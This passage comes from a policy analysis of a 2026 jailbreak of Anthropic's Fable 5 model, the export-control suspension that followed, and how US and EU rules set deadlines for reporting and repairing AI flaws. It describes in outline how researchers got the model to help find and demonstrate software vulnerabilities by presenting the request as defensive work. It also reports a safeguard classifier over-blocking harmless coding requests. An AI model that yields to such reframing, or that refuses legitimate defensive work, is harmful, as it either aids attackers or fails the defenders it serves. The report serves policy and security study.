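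- 11 June: Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentions it to White House officials on a call about something else, then tells the Treasury secretary.
- 12 June, 1 p.m.: Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down.
- 12 June, 5:21 p.m.: Anthropic receives an export-control order that bars foreign nationals from using either model, including those on its own staff.
- 12 June, about 10 p.m.: Users lose access. Anthropic can't check nationality in real time, so it suspends both models for everyone.
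- 26 June: The Commerce Department lets a list of organizations use Mythos 5 again.
- 30 June: The department lifts the controls on both models.
- 1 July: Fable 5 returns with a new safeguard classifier.

### What the repair blocked and what it cost

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure covers only that technique, and Anthropic gives no rate for reworded versions. It also describes no change to the model, so the repair was a mitigation.

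The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during "routine coding and debugging tasks", but Anthropic did not publish how many more. Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and helped write the international standards for vulnerability disclosure, objects that coding and debugging are defenders' daily work. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she points out that most organizations will never qualify for Mythos, so their blocked requests will go to a weaker model. If she is right, fixing this jailbreak has slowed the repair of ordinary software. How much depends on how often the classifier blocks harmless requests and how much worse the weaker model is at the same work.

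A US official told Axios that two agencies, CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), found Anthropic's initial changes inadequate and that Anthropic then made more (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts can be true, since safeguards can be strong in general and still fail to block one technique.

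### How serious the flaw was

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said the jailbreak got past the barrier between the public model and Mythos's unrestricted cyber abilities. He argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that five other companies also found a workaround.

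Anthropic called the flaw narrow. It said Amazon's technique got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could produce the same demonstration.

Moussouris read Amazon's unpublished paper at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used code with flaws that were already known or had been planted for the test. Fable refused a direct request to look for the flaws, but it helped when the researchers presented the task as ordinary defensive work. They still had to do several steps by hand. She concludes that Anthropic couldn't meaningfully fix this behavior without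 making the model worse at defense.

More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm Spencer Fane. The letter is weaker support than it looks, because Moussouris says her colleagues in the industry had not read the paper.

The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that Amazon's examples gave attackers nothing new. It is less informative about the technique, because easy targets can't show whether the same approach would also unlock help with vulnerabilities that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, but the public evidence for this is mostly Anthropic's own summary and the judgment of one outside expert it chose. The government has published even less to support its view.

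### Whether Anthropic declined to fix it

Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source familiar with the calls told Fox Business that the company dismissed the government's first concerns. A source close to Anthropic replied that officials had given no details and that the company never refused to fix anything. Anthropic said in its 12 June statement that the order did not specify the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence.

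The two sides also disagree about the launch. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an official says Anthropic knew a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway, while Anthropic says the government explicitly approved the release. Both claims could be true, and Anthropic had said publicly that it expected people to find some jailbreaks.

Anthropic clearly declined to withdraw the models voluntarily, since they stayed online until the order arrived. It is less clear whether it also declined to repair them. Anthropic could meet the government's 90-minute deadline only by taking the models down, because nobody could have trained and tested a new classifier in that time. Sangfor's routine process takes at least 16 hours. But Amazon had told Anthropic about the flaw before the government called, so Anthropic could have answered with a repair date. No such date appears in these accounts.

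### What the order sped up

The order got the models offline within nine hours of the afternoon call, but the repair took much longer. Fable returned 20 to 22 days after Amazon's report, depending on which day Amazon sent it. Anthropic, Amazon and Cursor had fixed prompt injections in their coding agents in 11, 12 and 29 days, respectively, without a government order.

Training the classifier probably took only part of that time. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, several agencies took part in the technical talks, and agency heads approved the changes one by one. An order can therefore add delay, because the company has to persuade officials that the repair is good enough.

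No one can know how long Anthropic would have taken to repair the flaw without the order. The company regarded the flaw as minor, and on its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, a jailbreak that gives attackers no new capability gets the lowest level. Anthropic might well have left the repair for a later update. The order probably sped up the repair, but the flaw may not have deserved the priority.

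The government's response was also inconsistent with how it had treated other jailbreaks. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that in April the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The US government did not force that model offline. An administration official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they did not exceed the bar set by Mythos. Worrying about a more capable model is reasonable, but the argument is weaker if the jailbreak produced only what GPT-5.5 could already do.

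### Acting before severity is agreed

Officials sometimes have to act before they know how bad a flaw is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that suspending a model costs its users $20 million a day, and that leaving it online would cause $400 million of damage a day if a jailbreak turned out to be serious. Suspending the model is worthwhile if the chance that the jailbreak is serious exceeds 5%, and officials who have just heard from six companies could reasonably estimate a higher chance.

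If tests over the next three days show that weaker models give the same answers, and the chance falls to 1%, the expected damage drops to $4 million a day and the suspension costs five times as much as it saves. The same reasoning that supports an immediate suspension can support ending it a few days later. In the actual case, the models stayed offline for more than two weeks after Anthropic first said publicly that other models could do the same.

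The illustration leaves out the government's other worries. Semafor reported that officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, and tests of the jailbreak could not have shown whether it had. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this suspicion in their conversations about the jailbreak.

CNAS proposes that CAISI and the NSA run a permanent process for handling jailbreak reports. They would reproduce the attack and its variants, try it on other companies' models, assess its severity, share the information across government and decide what to publish. The severity assessment would consider how many kinds of request the jailbreak works for, whether it works only in a single exchange or also in long agent tasks, how dangerous the resulting help is, and how many people can obtain the technique. The response could range from a patch to identity checks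 or complete withdrawal of the model. The government could also help likely targets defend themselves.

Trying the attack on other models would have directly addressed the main dispute over Fable. But CNAS sets no time limit for the assessment, so a dangerous jailbreak could stay open while officials test it. A short automatic suspension that lapses unless tests confirm the danger would deal with both problems, but it would cause some needless interruptions.

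### An order without a standard

The legal basis of the order is uncertain. It was an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a license to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users from particular countries but applied to all foreign nationals. The essay also gives reasons to doubt that answering a prompt releases the model's technology to the user, who never receives the weights or the source code. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June.

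According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau responsible for export controls, told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. He denied that the order was based on a phone call and said the government had evaluated the risks itself.

The letter that lifted the controls set no clear standard either. According to Spencer Fane, Anthropic promised to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on release standards, and to report malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the right to impose the controls again if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, but the letter has no precise criteria for doing so and provides no way to appeal. Other developers could not learn from the letter which jailbreaks they have to fix or how soon.

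Anthropic made more specific promises of its own. It will notify the government about significant jailbreaks, share the new safeguards for testing, and watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. For the most severe class, it will begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity, but it gave no date for a finished repair.

The threat of another order may also change how developers set their safeguards. Moussouris thinks every US developer is now under pressure to make its classifiers oversensitive. One publicized jailbreak could take a company's best model off the market, while the burden of false alarms is spread over many users.

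### Deadlines for flaws under attack

The government's routine rules on ordinary software have a longer record. CISA has kept a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) since 2021. A directive required federal civilian agencies to fix each listed flaw by a set date, usually two weeks away for recent flaws. Agencies had to report their progress, but CISA did not penalize those that missed a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

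These deadlines bind the software's users, so they shorten the time it takes to deploy a patch. They affect a vendor that has not yet written a patch only through its customers.

On 10 June 2026 CISA (2026) issued a revised directive, BOD 26-04, which combines and updates the earlier rules. The deadline now depends on four questions:

- Can people reach the affected system from the internet?
- Are attackers already exploiting the flaw?
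- Can an attacker fully automate the attack?
- Would it give the attacker control of the system?

If the answer to all four questions is yes, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must check whether attackers have broken in. The deadlines become binding after 180 days, on 7 December 2026, so no one has measured the revision's effect yet.

The directive also lets agencies postpone less urgent work. At one large agency that CISA examined, only 1% of vulnerabilities had a three-day deadline, while 60% could wait for the next system upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue, expects three-day deadlines to be more common than that and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

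Organizations appear to fix listed flaws sooner than unlisted ones. CISA reported in 2023 that federal agencies fixed listed flaws nine days faster on average, and 36 days faster on systems exposed to the internet. Bitsight, which scans organizations' systems from outside, found a much wider gap among organizations in general. Its *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (2024) gives a median repair time of 174 days for listed flaws and 621 days for unlisted ones.

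Those gaps overstate the catalogue's effect. CISA lists a flaw only if attackers are using it and a clear remedy exists, and both would lead organizations to fix it faster anyway. Bitsight's comparison is better evidence. It found that federal agencies were more likely than other organizations to meet CISA's deadlines, although both groups face the same flaws and only the agencies have to meet them. But agencies may also differ from other organizations in staff and equipment, which could explain some of the difference.

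Verizon found that 26% of listed flaws were fully remediated in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to full resolution rose to 43 days, though that median must leave out most of the unfixed cases. The decline suggests that a public list of urgent flaws is not enough by itself. It doesn't show that CISA's deadlines fail where they apply, because most organizations have no duty to follow them.

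For AI, the catalogue is useful mainly for bugs in software that customers install, such as a coding agent. A flaw must have a CVE record to be listed, and nearly all jailbreaks lack one. Customers of a hosted model also have nothing to patch.

The directive does not bind contractors, but it tells agencies to review their contracts with companies that support or run their systems, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). FedRAMP (2026), which approves cloud services for government use, will also require matching rules on detecting and responding to vulnerabilities by 7 December. An AI company that sells a hosted assistant to federal agencies through FedRAMP would have to follow them.

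### What the law requires of AI vendors

Most of the newer laws that apply to AI vendors have precise deadlines for reporting and only general duties to repair.

| Law | Duty to report | Duty to repair | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Exploited vulnerabilities: first warning within 24 hours | Fix vulnerabilities "without delay" | Reporting since 11 September 2026; repair from 11 December 2027 |
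| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents, "without undue delay" | Mitigate systemic risks; no deadline for a particular flaw | Duties since August 2025; enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents: 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Follow the company's own published safety framework | Since January 2026 |
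| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents: 72 hours | Follow the company's own published safety framework | From January 2027 |

**The Cyber Resilience Act** covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must warn the authorities within 24 hours, send them a fuller notification within 72 hours, and inform affected users. A final report is due 14 days after a fix or mitigation becomes available, so a manufacturer that produces neither has no deadline for that report.

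A researcher's report triggers these duties only if there is also evidence of an attack. Rehberger's reports about coding agents, for example, would not have triggered the 24-hour deadline on their own.

The repair duties that begin in December 2027 would affect more of the delays described in earlier sections. Manufacturers will have to publish a contact address for vulnerability reports and adopt a disclosure policy. In the Edinburgh study, 36% of AI vendors had no public channel for reports. Manufacturers will also have to release security updates separately from new features where technically feasible, which should prevent delays like the one at Cursor, which held a finished repair for its next major release. The Act requires repairs "without delay" but gives no number of days, so the deadline is still open to argument.

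A coding agent installed on a laptop clearly falls under the Act. A chatbot used only through a web browser is a harder case, because the Act covers remote services mainly as parts of a product. Jailbreaks also fit poorly, because the Act defines exploitation as an attack on a system without its owner's permission, and a person who jailbreaks a chatbot may be using an ordinary account.

**The EU AI Act** requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. A serious incident involves harm such as a death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure, so a dangerous jailbreak that nobody has misused doesn't count. The EU's voluntary code of practice adds reporting deadlines that range from two days for disrupted infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms,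 with five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights.

The Act also gives the European Commission a power similar to the one the US government used against Fable. If an official evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to mitigate the risk, and can restrict or recall the model. Because the Commission must evaluate the model first, its orders should be better founded but take longer.

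Providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as tools that screen job applicants, must report incidents under separate rules, generally within 15 days. Those rules were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main high-risk requirements.

**California's SB 53** also focuses on harm that has already happened. Its "critical safety incidents" include deaths or injuries caused by stolen model weights or by loss of control over a model. One category, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This category makes SB 53 unusual in covering a behavioral flaw, but most jailbreaks fall outside the law until someone uses them to cause a catastrophe.

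SB 53 comes closest to imposing a repair duty by holding large developers to their own promises. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. If a framework promised to mitigate a universal jailbreak within ten days, the state could enforce that promise. The law doesn't require a framework to set such a deadline, so a company takes on less legal risk by staying vague than by committing to one.

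These laws may eventually produce better records of how companies respond to incidents. California exempts individual incident reports from public records requests, but from 2027 its emergency services office must publish anonymized annual summaries. SB 53 does not require companies to report most unexploited flaws, so the summaries will cover few of the jailbreaks and prompt injections whose repair times outsiders cannot measure now.
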